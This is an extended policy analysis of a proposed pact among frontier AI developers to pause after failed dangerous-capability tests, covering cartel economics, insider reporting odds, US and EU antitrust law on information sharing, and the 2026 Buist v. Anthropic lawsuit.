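In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for deciding when developers should stop. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, summarizes it in five steps:

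1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and doesn't publish related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models and research.
4. Researchers analyze the dangerous capability, and developers put precautions in place.
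5. Work resumes only once certain safety thresholds are met.

The scheme has four versions, which correspond roughly to different kinds of cooperation between ordinary competitors.

| Version | What holds developers to it | Rough counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | A firm that follows a rival's price rise without any agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | A cartel with written quotas |
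| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, which tells everyone when a model fails | AC-Treuhand, which collected each producer's figures |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | The Texas oil quotas |

The scheme is safer than a trigger strategy in one respect. After a bad signal, the firms in Green and Porter's model all produce more, whereas these developers all do less. A false alarm therefore delays useful work but doesn't expose the public to extra danger.

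Pausing together should also give developers less reason to hide a failed test. Suppose a developer would lose 20 if it paused alone, because customers would leave, but only 5 if its rivals paused too. If it hid the failure, it would have a 20% chance of being exposed and losing 60, which is an expected loss of 12. It would therefore hide the failure if it had to pause alone, but report it if everyone paused.

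False alarms could still make the scheme unpopular. If six developers each test four models a year, and each test wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^24, or 71%. Requiring a model to fail two independent tests would cut this to about 6%. But if each test catches 90% of dangerous models, only 81% of them would fail both.

Members could also disagree about which models are similar enough to pause. A developer might argue that its model was different, much as Showa Denko brought out a 28.75-inch electrode that fell between the cartel's standard sizes. A developer that was behind might welcome a pause and push for a broad definition of similarity. An auditor shared by all the developers would be better placed to settle these arguments than the developers themselves.

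There is a precedent for AI developers sharing an auditor. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That exercise assessed risk but couldn't make any developer pause. A shared auditor would also be an attractive target because it would hold several rivals' secrets. METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

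### Limits on risk or limits on computing

Alaga and Schuett's scheme limits what models may be able to do, whereas a cartel quota limits how much a member makes. A limit on risk is closer to the purpose of a pact, since it lets safe work continue and leaves developers free to do better than the minimum, but it is harder to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. Under a pact, such a disagreement could decide whether the whole industry stopped.

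Vague wording makes agreements harder to police. OpenAI's charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Felstead points out that the charter doesn't define "close" or specify which projects qualify.

Inspectors can count chips more objectively than they can test models, but the amount of computing is only sometimes a good guide to danger. A pact could require tests for models above a computing limit and use the results to decide whether developers must pause. The cartel record offers some support for combining the two measures, since Phoebus used voltage statistics to catch a breach of its bulb standard that its laboratory tests could have missed.

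### Insiders who might report a breach

A secret training run needs more accomplices than a secret discount. Suppose 50 people know that a developer has broken a pact, and each independently has a 2% chance of exposing it. By the formula Stigler used for leaked discounts, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98^50 = 0.64.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well because they can check many kinds of claims. But colleagues may not decide independently whether to speak up, because they may all believe their company is the most careful, or all fear for their jobs and stock. If there is a 50% chance that a shared belief or fear keeps everyone silent, and each person otherwise has a 4% chance of speaking up, each person's overall chance is still 2%.

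| People who know | Chance of exposure if they decide independently | Chance with shared loyalty or fear |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

If employees share the same loyalty or fear, the chance of exposure can't rise above 50%, however many of them know. An outside evaluator who doesn't depend on the company's success could therefore raise that chance more than hundreds of extra employees would.

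The number of people who need to know about a forbidden project may also be falling. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If AI agents did most of the work on such a project, a small group might be able to run it.

Leniency would work differently in a pact than in a cartel. Immunity breaks up cartels because each company fears that another will confess first. A developer that cheats alone has no partner who could confess, so the pressure has to come from the risk that its own employees will report it. Suppose it would lose 100 if someone exposed the breach but only 30 if it confessed. It should confess once the chance of exposure exceeds 30%. If each employee had a small, independent chance of reporting the breach, the developer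 might confess with 50 employees but stay silent with ten. Rewards for employees who report breaches could therefore encourage companies to confess too.

### A breach that ends the game

The theory of repeated games assumes that members of an agreement can punish a cheater later, but a developer that gained a decisive lead might no longer care what its rivals did. The invented example below shows how much this could matter.

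Take the earlier profits of 10 for keeping an agreement, 18 for a period of cheating and 4 after a collapse, with a discount factor of 0.9. Keeping the pact is then worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, and cheating is worth 18 + 0.9 × 4/(1 − 0.9) = 54. Now suppose that cheating also has a chance q of producing a permanent lead worth 60 a period. The value of cheating becomes

18 + (1 − q) × 36 + q × 540 = 54 + 504q.

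This exceeds 100 once q is above 46/504, or about 9%. Even if the other members could reduce a cheater without a lead to zero profit forever, the threshold would rise only to 15%. The table shows that even a temporary lead can cause trouble.

| How long the lead lasts | Chance of a lead at which cheating pays | The same, if a cheater otherwise earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 91% | Never pays |
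| 5 periods | 22% | 37% |
| 10 periods | 14% | 23% |
| Permanently | 9% | 15% |

Early detection helps more than harsher punishment. If an undetected breach had a 30% chance of producing a permanent lead, inspectors would need to stop about 70% of breaches before the lead appeared. Making the winner share its gains could also help. If it kept only 20 a period instead of 60, cheating would be worthwhile only when the chance of a lead was above 32%. But someone would have to be strong enough to enforce the sharing, and the winner's former rivals might not be. Preventing breaches from starting, for example by controlling access to chips, avoids that problem.

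Nobody knows how likely a decisive lead is. According to Lorica, METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If a better model helps its owner build the next one faster, a small lead could grow. But Amodei sees short gaps between the leading US developers, which suggests that they have usually caught up with each other so far.

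### What an open pact could do

Illegal cartels had to hide their agreements. If competition law allowed a developer pact, its members could publish the terms, write penalties into contracts, and ask courts or arbitrators to collect them. Inspectors could work openly, and employees would know what counted as a breach. Cloud providers could refuse to run uncertified training jobs, as railroads in Texas could refuse uncertified oil.

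An open pact could also require compensation for small violations. A developer that used a million chip-hours above its limit might lose 1.5 million from its next allowance. The extra half million would make up for the delay, which OPEC+'s scheme doesn't account for. With a discount factor of 0.9 between periods, losing 1.5 million later would be equivalent to losing 1.35 million now, more than the developer gained. Compensating rivals, as the citric acid producers did, would make less sense because the people exposed to extra danger would get nothing. No cut to a later allowance could make up for a breach that had already produced a decisive lead.

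### Whether restraint pays

The history of cartels gives supporters of a pact among AI developers some reason for optimism. Companies that distrusted each other and couldn't enforce their agreements in court often kept them for years, although many quick failures may have gone unrecorded. Such a pact might not need to last that long. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make their models safer.

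The main reason to doubt the comparison is that cartels raise their members' profits, and a safety pact might lower them. Axios describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing but all would be better off if none did. Restraint may benefit the public, however, without raising the companies' profits. Suppose each developer makes a profit of 10 per period under a pact and 12 under open competition, because new models bring in new customers. Each developer then does better without a pact, however quickly the others would detect cheating.

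Developers might still prefer a pact if it saved them enough on training costs, or if they cared enough about avoiding a disaster that would also hurt them. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work and let them keep their commercial advantage. But if most of the benefit goes to outsiders, as it does with cleaner car exhaust, better monitoring won't give developers a reason to join. Governments would then have to require restraint or make racing less profitable.

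## How competition law treats information exchange

To police a pact, AI developers would have to share information that competitors normally keep secret, such as how many chips they use and when they plan to train their next model. Competition authorities distrust such exchanges because cartels have used them to check that members were keeping their agreements. In the United States and Europe, an exchange can be illegal even if the companies never agreed on a price or an output limit.

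### Two rules and two roles

American courts have two main ways of judging agreements between competitors. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain agreements, such as price-fixing, without weighing their justification. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2024), a brief in a private lawsuit over pork prices, describes the usual steps of a rule-of-reason case:

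1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harmed competition, or that the companies had market power and the agreement was likely to do harm.
2. The defendant offers a justification that concerns competition, for instance that the exchange lowered costs.
3. The plaintiff shows that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way, or that the harm outweighs it.

Information exchange can be evidence of a cartel. If the lysine producers had denied their agreement, the monthly sales figures they sent to Ajinomoto would have helped prosecutors prove it, and the per se rule would have applied to the agreement. A plaintiff can also challenge the exchange itself without proving any other agreement, and courts then use the rule of reason.

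Exchanging information can harm customers even without a cartel or any agreement between sellers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a seller earns 20 a unit on 1,000 units a month. If it cuts its price by 5 for a month, it sells at a rate of 1,500 units a month until its rivals match the cut, and 1,000 after that. If the rivals don't notice all month, the seller earns 15 × 1,500 = 22,500 instead of 20,000. If a data service shows them the cut after a week, the seller earns only about 16,900, so it leaves its price alone and customers don't get the lower price.

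The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) in a case against Agri Stats, a data company that serves meat processors, calls this softening competition. It also warns that an exchange can help an existing cartel detect and punish cheating, and can make a future cartel easier to set up.

### What American courts have looked at

In the 1920s, the Supreme Court reached opposite conclusions about two trade associations in the lumber business. *American Column and Lumber* (1921) concerned 365 hardwood producers with about a third of the country's output. They reported the price and buyer of every sale to their association, which could audit the reports. In return, the association sent members detailed figures, forecasts and warnings against overproduction. The Court found the arrangement illegal. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that members were still free to set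 their own prices and output, and that the information helped scattered mills compete intelligently.

In *Maple Flooring* (1925), the US Supreme Court allowed an information exchange among 22 companies that made about 70% of US maple, beech and birch flooring. Their association circulated average costs and figures on completed sales. It didn't name customers and, from 1923, didn't show which mill had made each sale. Trade journals published the statistics, and members didn't discuss future prices at their meetings.

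In *Sugar Institute* (1936), the Court let refiners keep announcing their prices publicly. It objected that they had taken steps to hold each other to those prices and had withheld statistics from buyers.

In *Container Corporation* (1969), eighteen makers of cardboard boxes, with 90% of the market in the southeastern United States, exchanged prices directly rather than through an association. Each would tell a rival, on request, what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer. They did so irregularly and could stop whenever they liked. The Court still ruled against them, because boxes were alike, buyers cared mostly about price, and a company that learned a rival's price usually matched it. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, doubting that the exchange had affected prices, which had been falling while the number of manufacturers in the region rose from 30 to 51.

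Companies sometimes have an innocent reason to ask about a rival's price. Makers of gypsum wallboard telephoned each other to check what customers told them about competing offers, which, as Stigler noted, buyers sometimes invent. A US law against price discrimination also let a seller give one customer a special discount to match a rival's offer, and the companies said they were checking that the offers were real. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this excuse for exchanging prices. But it held that such exchanges aren't illegal per se and that a criminal conviction requires proof of intent, so the companies' convictions did not stand.

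*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) applied the same reasoning to wages. Fourteen oil and chemical companies, which employed most of the industry's professional staff, shared detailed salary data through surveys. The figures were averages, but some covered as few as three companies. A federal appeals court found that the companies could use them to work out each other's salary budgets. The ruling only revived a lawsuit that a lower court had dismissed, although the Department of Justice cites it as a case in which a court condemned the sharing of averages.

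Courts have drawn five main factors from these cases:

- **Market structure.** An exchange is more dangerous among a few companies that sell similar products, since each can respond easily to the others.
- **Age.** Old figures are less useful for matching a rival's price.
- **Detail.** Figures for one company or customer reveal more than an average.
- **Current or future plans.** A company that knows what its rivals intend to do can follow them before customers benefit from any difference.
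- **Public access.** Buyers can use published figures to bargain, but figures that only sellers see give sellers an advantage.

No single factor decides a case. In *North Texas Specialty Physicians* (2008), a doctors' group asked its members what minimum fees they would accept and reported only the mean, median and mode. An appeals court upheld a finding that sharing even these figures harmed competition. For example, a doctor willing to accept $100 had a reason to hold out for more after learning that the average was $120. In 2023, however, a judge rejected an information-sharing claim in a case about chicken after the plaintiffs' expert conceded that the data were only "high-level".

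Some of these factors are a problem for designing a developer pact, because monitoring works best with recent figures for each member. The Department of Justice also counts reliability as a risk, giving the example of data audited by a trusted third party. An auditor can therefore make an exchange more suspect, although developers could hardly police a pact without one.

### The safety zone and four AI developers

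In 1993, the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), began telling companies when they would normally leave an exchange alone. They wrote this "safety zone", a type of safe harbor, for health care and expanded it in 1996, but companies in other industries relied on it too. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, from a technology policy think tank, give the conditions:

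1. A third party manages the collection.
2. The data are more than three months old.
3. At least five participants provide the data behind each statistic.
4. No participant's data make up more than 25% of the weight of any statistic.
5. Nobody can identify any participant's data from the results.

An exchange that failed these conditions wasn't automatically illegal, but it lost the agencies' assurance.

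Suppose that four AI developers use 40, 30, 20 and 10 million chip-hours in a quarter. They report these figures to an accountant, who sends them only the total of 100 million, four months later. The exchange meets the first two conditions but fails the other three:

- There are four contributors, not five. A fifth developer that used 5 million chip-hours would fix this, but the largest would still account for 38% of the total.
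- Two developers exceed the 25% limit. Publishing a simple average would give each an equal weight of exactly 25%, but there would still be only four of them.
- The largest developer can subtract its own 40 million and learn that the others used 60 million. If public evidence about data centers puts one rival at 18 to 22 million and another at 8 to 12 million, the third must have used between 26 and 34 million.

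A larger group could meet the conditions but would learn little about cheating. If six developers each use 20 million chip-hours and one secretly doubles its use, the total rises by 17%. The others see the increase more than three months later and can't tell which developer caused it.

### Withdrawal and a search for new rules

The Justice Department withdrew the safety zone in February 2023, and the FTC followed that July. In December 2024, both agencies withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000. They said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements, risked creating safe harbors that the antitrust statutes don't contain, and failed to address technologies such as AI and pricing algorithms.

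The 2000 guidelines had also contained two safety zones. One covered most collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. The other covered joint research if at least three independent rivals could do similar research. If there were six leading AI developers, a joint project of three could have qualified under the second zone, but a project of four would not have, because only two rivals would have remained outside it.

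ITIF argues that no legal or economic development justified dropping the information safety zone, and wants the agencies to restore and extend it. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* also favors clear limits on the number and market share of contributors. Both think tanks stress that most cooperation is harmless. The opposing concern is that companies can now exchange data faster and in more detail than in 1996, and may be able to identify a competitor even in a table that meets the numerical limits.

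On February 23, 2026, under a new administration, the DOJ and FTC asked the public what new guidance on competitor collaboration should contain. The FTC's announcement mentioned algorithmic pricing and data sharing as possible topics. The agencies had not released a draft when *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, by the law firm Wiley, discussed the inquiry that spring. Companies therefore have to rely on court decisions and on settlements involving other companies.

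The agencies have been more lenient about some technical information. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they have suggested that properly structured exchanges about cyber threats are unlikely to cause antitrust problems. An AI developer that warned its rivals about a new attack would have a stronger antitrust defense than one that told them how much computing power its next model would need.

### Meat prices and apartment rents

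Agri Stats collected data directly from meat processors' accounting systems, audited the data and sent back reports that usually named each company and plant. The weekly figures were 6 to 13 days old. A chicken processor could learn that its price for a particular cut ranked fifth out of six, and how much more it would earn by charging the national average. Some product categories covered only two processors. Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to grocery stores and restaurants.

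The government sued in September 2023. Its economist, Marc Rysman, found that chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise prices that the reports showed were low as to cut prices that the reports showed were high. He also estimated that, after controlling for other factors, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% when processors stopped taking part.

Those last two estimates may overstate the harm from the reports, because the private lawsuits that led Agri Stats to suspend its pork and turkey reports could also have frightened processors into ending other forms of collusion. Evidence on bacon partly avoids this problem, because bacon prices rose by more than 20% after Agri Stats began reporting on it, and lawsuits can't explain an increase. Agri Stats says its reports helped chicken companies expand production and reduce costs, according to a statement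 quoted in Agri-Pulse's *DOJ, Agri Stats reach settlement*.

These claims never went to trial because the two sides settled on May 7. In February 2026, the judge had refused to decide the government's case without a trial, according to MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026). The settlement requires Agri Stats to stop its sales reports, stop giving production and cost figures for individual companies or plants, and accept a monitor, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Agri Stats to End Exchange of Competitively Sensitive Information*.

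The table compares the settlement's main limits on the remaining reports with the conditions of the old safety zone. The limits on contributors apply to statistics that cover at least half of the sales of a given meat.

| | 1996 safety zone | Agri Stats settlement | Four developers in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | At least five | At least three | Four |
| Largest contributor | 25% | 70% | 40% |
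| Age of data | Over three months | 45 days on average, or 90 days for production decisions | Four months |
| Who can get the results | No condition | Any interested buyer, for most reports | Members only |

The settlement is looser than the safety zone on every measure except public access. If one processor supplies 70% of the data, a 10% rise in its costs raises the average by 7%, so its rivals can learn a good deal about those costs from the average. The four developers would meet the settlement's numerical limits, but those limits bind only Agri Stats, and meeting them doesn't protect anyone else.

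In *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case*, the American Economic Liberties Project objects that the settlement still lets Agri Stats send consultants to competing processors, limited only by a promise not to advise on prices, which the group considers unenforceable. The settlement needs the judge's approval, but Agri Stats has had to follow its terms since May. The Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) opened a 60-day comment period on June 5.

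Private cases have continued separately. In September, a judge gave final approval to Agri Stats' settlement with direct buyers of pork (Vickers, 2026, *Agri Stats settlement ends direct purchasers' US pork price-fixing claims*). In October, another judge let some turkey buyers take claims against Tyson and one other company to trial but ruled for other defendants (Law360, *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit*).

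The government accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, of basing its recommendations on competing landlords' nonpublic data. The settlement described in the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) generally bars the software from using rivals' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a lease still in force.

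Apartment data have to be older than meat data because rents usually stay fixed for a year, while meat prices change much faster. In AI, where the length of tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months, three-month-old figures may have lost much of their commercial value, but a developer that broke a pact could also have gained a lead by then.

In May 2026, a federal judge approved the Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage didn't have to admit wrongdoing, and WSOC-TV reports that North Carolina is still pursuing its own case. In July, the Department filed a similar proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, a landlord (*Proposed Final Judgment*, 2026).

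The government had argued in a related private case that landlords who knowingly pooled private data in pricing software broke the law per se. ITIF reports that the court declined to apply the per se rule, partly because landlords ignored the recommendations as much as 10% to 20% of the time. In 2025, a federal appeals court held in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that competitors who independently choose the same pricing software haven't made an agreement with each other.

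### Stricter treatment in Europe

European Union law forbids agreements and looser forms of coordination that restrict competition by object or by effect. Coordination is a restriction by object when it is so likely to do harm that the authorities needn't prove its effects. In other cases, they must show actual or likely harm. Companies can still defend a restriction by proving that it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition.

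In June 2001, representatives of five Dutch mobile phone operators met and discussed cutting the commissions they paid dealers for signing up subscribers. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a single meeting could restrict competition by object, even though the companies had discussed dealers' commissions rather than customer prices. The court also presumes that companies that stay in the market use what they learned, unless they prove otherwise.

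The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines do not set a number of contributors or an age of data that makes an exchange safe. How old the data must be depends on the industry, including how often companies change their prices. The Commission's examples of restrictions by object include exchanges about future prices, production capacity and future product features that matter to consumers. A company that merely receives such information from a competitor can also break the law, unless it publicly distances itself or reports the contact to the authorities.

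The Court of Justice confirmed in July 2024 that an exchange of information can be a restriction by object even without a wider cartel. Portugal's competition authority had imposed fines totaling €225 million in a case against 14 banks. For more than a decade, the banks had shared monthly lending figures and planned changes in loan terms, including spreads (the margins banks add to a benchmark interest rate). The court held that the information must be confidential and strategic, and that planned changes in spreads qualified. A Lisbon appeals court threw out the fines in February 2025 because it found the authority had run out of time.

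An American court would usually apply the rule of reason to an exchange like the one among the Portuguese banks. A developer that privately told its rivals when it would release its next model, or what the model could do, would therefore face a greater legal risk in Europe, where the authorities might not have to prove any effect on the market.

### Go-betweens and safeguards

Sending data through an outsider doesn't make an exchange lawful, and the outsider can be liable too. The Commission fined AC-Treuhand a symbolic €1,000 for its part in the organic peroxides cartel, but €348,000 for its part in two later cartels in plastic additives. AC-Treuhand appealed against the later fines, arguing that it didn't make or sell the products. An adviser to the Court of Justice agreed, reasoning that a consultancy that doesn't compete in a market has no competition of its own to restrict. In 2015,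 the court ruled against AC-Treuhand because EU law covers anyone who knowingly helps a cartel, whichever market they are in.

American enforcers also pursue intermediaries that help competitors share information. Agri Stats was the only defendant in the government's case over its meat reports. In a case about poultry workers' pay, the Department of Justice (2023) sought court orders against consultants as well as the processors that had shared wage data.

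Lawyers use three main safeguards when competitors have a legitimate reason to share information. A clean team is a small group of employees who see a rival's data but take no part in commercial decisions and must keep the data confidential. Aggregation combines the companies' figures into a total or average. An independent trustee receives each company's data and passes on only the conclusions the companies need.

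Suppose a pact limits each of four developers to 100 million chip-hours a quarter, and they use 130, 90, 85 and 75 million.

| Safeguard | What the developers learn | Do they detect the breach? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean team | Nothing beyond the team's conclusions, if it keeps the figures confidential | Yes | Team members still work for a competitor and may later move to commercial jobs |
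| Aggregation | The group used 380 million, below its combined limit of 400 million | No | It hides the cheater as well as the secrets |
| Trustee | The first developer exceeded its limit | Yes | Everyone has to trust the trustee |

The trustee is the best of these for a pact, since it can name the cheater without showing any competitor's staff the others' figures. But AC-Treuhand did much the same when it calculated how far each peroxide producer was from its quota, and using a trustee doesn't make an unlawful agreement lawful. If the pact is lawful, the developers could argue at the third step of the rule of reason that a trustee is the least harmful way to check compliance.

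## How antitrust law applies to agreements among AI developers

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a developer that pauses on its own faces little risk under it. Developers that agree to pause together may have made an output restriction, which is an agreement among competitors to limit what they produce or sell. American courts usually hold such agreements illegal per se. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield studied the tension between competition law and cooperation on AI in 2021.

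The central legal difficulty, as Felstead observed, is that whatever makes a pause work also helps prove an agreement.

| Feature | Use in a pact | Use as evidence in court |
|---|---|---|
| Written commitment | Members know what counts as a breach | It sets out the limits the competitors accepted |
| Notice of a failed test | The other members know when to pause | One company's result led its rivals to hold back products |
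| Verification | Members can detect cheating | They expected each other to comply |
| Penalties | Cheating becomes unprofitable | They weren't free to act independently |

A pact without these features would carry less legal risk, but members could easily break it.

### Which kinds of pause are riskiest

Felstead grades the versions of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme by how much the developers commit to each other. The table also includes an arrangement from outside the scheme, in which developers publicly endorse each other's calls to slow down.

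| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer pauses alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low | It has made no agreement |
| Developers endorse each other's calls to slow down | Disputed | A plaintiff can present the statements as an offer and an acceptance |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor | Substantial, but easier to defend than a direct pact | One developer's failed test makes its rivals pause |
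| Developers sign a pact with each other | High | A court could condemn it per se as an output restriction |
| A statute requires developers to pause | Low | Obeying the law isn't a conspiracy |

The shared auditor is the hardest case to judge. A developer that would sign its contract with the auditor regardless of what the others did could argue that it had only bought a safety service. But few developers would want to pause while their rivals kept going. A contract that takes effect only once the others have signed solves that problem, and it also gives a court a reason to treat all the contracts as one agreement.

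A promise by one company can turn into an agreement with another. In its charter, for example, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that OpenAI could stop competing without the rival's consent, but the rival would presumably have to consent to OpenAI's help. The two would then have an agreement under which OpenAI didn't compete.

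A court might not apply the per se rule to a pact this unusual. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said it ordinarily condemns output limits per se. It still used the rule of reason, because college football can't exist without some agreement among rival teams. AI developers would have a weaker argument for the rule of reason, since each can build models without the others.

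### Whether safety can justify less competition

Developers might lose even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and the Court wasn't willing to make an exception for every product that could hurt people if made badly.

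The developers' argument is uncomfortably similar, because they also believe that competition makes companies cut corners. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is fundamentally different because its catastrophic risks fall largely on outsiders. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test.

The scale of the danger is a better distinction than harm to outsiders, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. But a judge who accepted that distinction would have to decide how great a danger justifies how much lost competition. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids such balancing, and warns that allowing it could turn other social and economic goals into excuses for restricting competition.

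The engineers' rule was also broader than a well-designed pause would be. It banned price bidding on every project, regardless of safety. A pause could apply only to models that had failed a test, and developers could still compete on price and on everything else they sell.

Developers might do better to argue that cooperation improves competition. Customers can't easily judge whether a model is safe, so shared tests could help them choose between models. This argument supports publishing test results but is a poor defense of a pause, because well-informed customers could avoid a dangerous model without one. Their choices wouldn't protect other people from the model, but *Professional Engineers* makes it hard to defend an agreement on the ground that it prevents such harm.

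### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei called for pacing, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of their models, and want triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement. The plaintiffs, who are from Florida and California according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in Northern California on behalf of paid subscribers nationwide.

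Price-fixing plaintiffs usually have to uncover secret meetings. The *Buist* plaintiffs rely on what executives said in public and on press reports, and they have no internal documents or confidential witnesses, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, and Stan describe the sequence they allege:

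- **July.** Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement acknowledging intense pressure not to slow down alone. Company representatives then began meeting regularly.
- **September 12.** Amodei published his essay. Within about an hour, Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, also endorsed the essay.
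- **September 14.** Altman said AI progress should be slower than it could be.
- **September 15.** OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been working together for several weeks.

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. But Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan, which is to take in embedded evaluators, and that step doesn't limit what a company can build. An executive can also believe that the whole industry should slow down without promising that their own company will. The private meetings could be stronger evidence, depending on what the companies discussed there.

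Harm will also be hard to prove. The plaintiffs claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that they pay the same price for a worse product than they would have got under competition. To use invented figures, suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, and without the agreement the same $20 would have bought a model worth $3 more. If 10 million subscribers each lose $3 a month for six months, their total loss is $180 million, and triple damages would be $540 million.

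To recover damages, the plaintiffs would have to show when the better models would have appeared, a question that the lawsuits over American smog controls never resolved. They concede that products don't yet show any effect, because development takes months. Their request for an order to end the agreement depends less on past losses. They argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and to release new models. Anthropic's later delay in training its next model is more concrete than a change in incentives, but the plaintiffs would have to connect it to an agreement with the other companies.

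As of October 3, the companies hadn't responded in court and the judge hadn't certified a class, which the plaintiffs need in order to represent other subscribers. The responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the first case conference was set for December 23, 2026.

Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. In the example, a company that saw only a 10% chance of losing, but would have to pay the whole award if it lost, would face an expected cost of $54 million plus years of legal fees. Felstead adds that state attorneys general can also sue, whatever federal enforcers decide.

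### The argument over a waiver

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem, writing that it would help if the US government mediated talks between developers, or at least issued "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

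Stan reports that the *Buist* plaintiffs present Amodei's request as proof that the companies understood the antitrust risk, and the decision to go ahead anyway as proof of intent. Amodei's request is at least as consistent with wanting to obey the law. If courts accepted the first argument, companies would have a reason not to ask what the law allows.

A waiver for conversations would also do less than either side implies. It might let developers discuss test results or ways to verify a pause, but not necessarily promise to pause. If only a federal agency granted it, subscribers could still sue the developers.

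FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objected three days after Amodei's essay. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while also lobbying for regulation. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he thought such companies wanted barriers to protect them from new competitors. But Ferguson doesn't oppose all guidance for competitors, since he dissented when the FTC withdrew its collaboration guidelines in 2024.

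Other critics were harsher. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and that the Trump administration called this "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The criticism fits some proposals better than others. A pact that restrained only the leading developers would do little to protect them, because it would help smaller rivals catch up. Regulation could protect the leaders if it also covered newcomers. If outside evaluators cost $20 million a year, for example, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a company with $50 million would spend 40%. Amodei's legislative plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, so its effect on newcomers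 would depend on where Congress drew that line and how much compliance cost.

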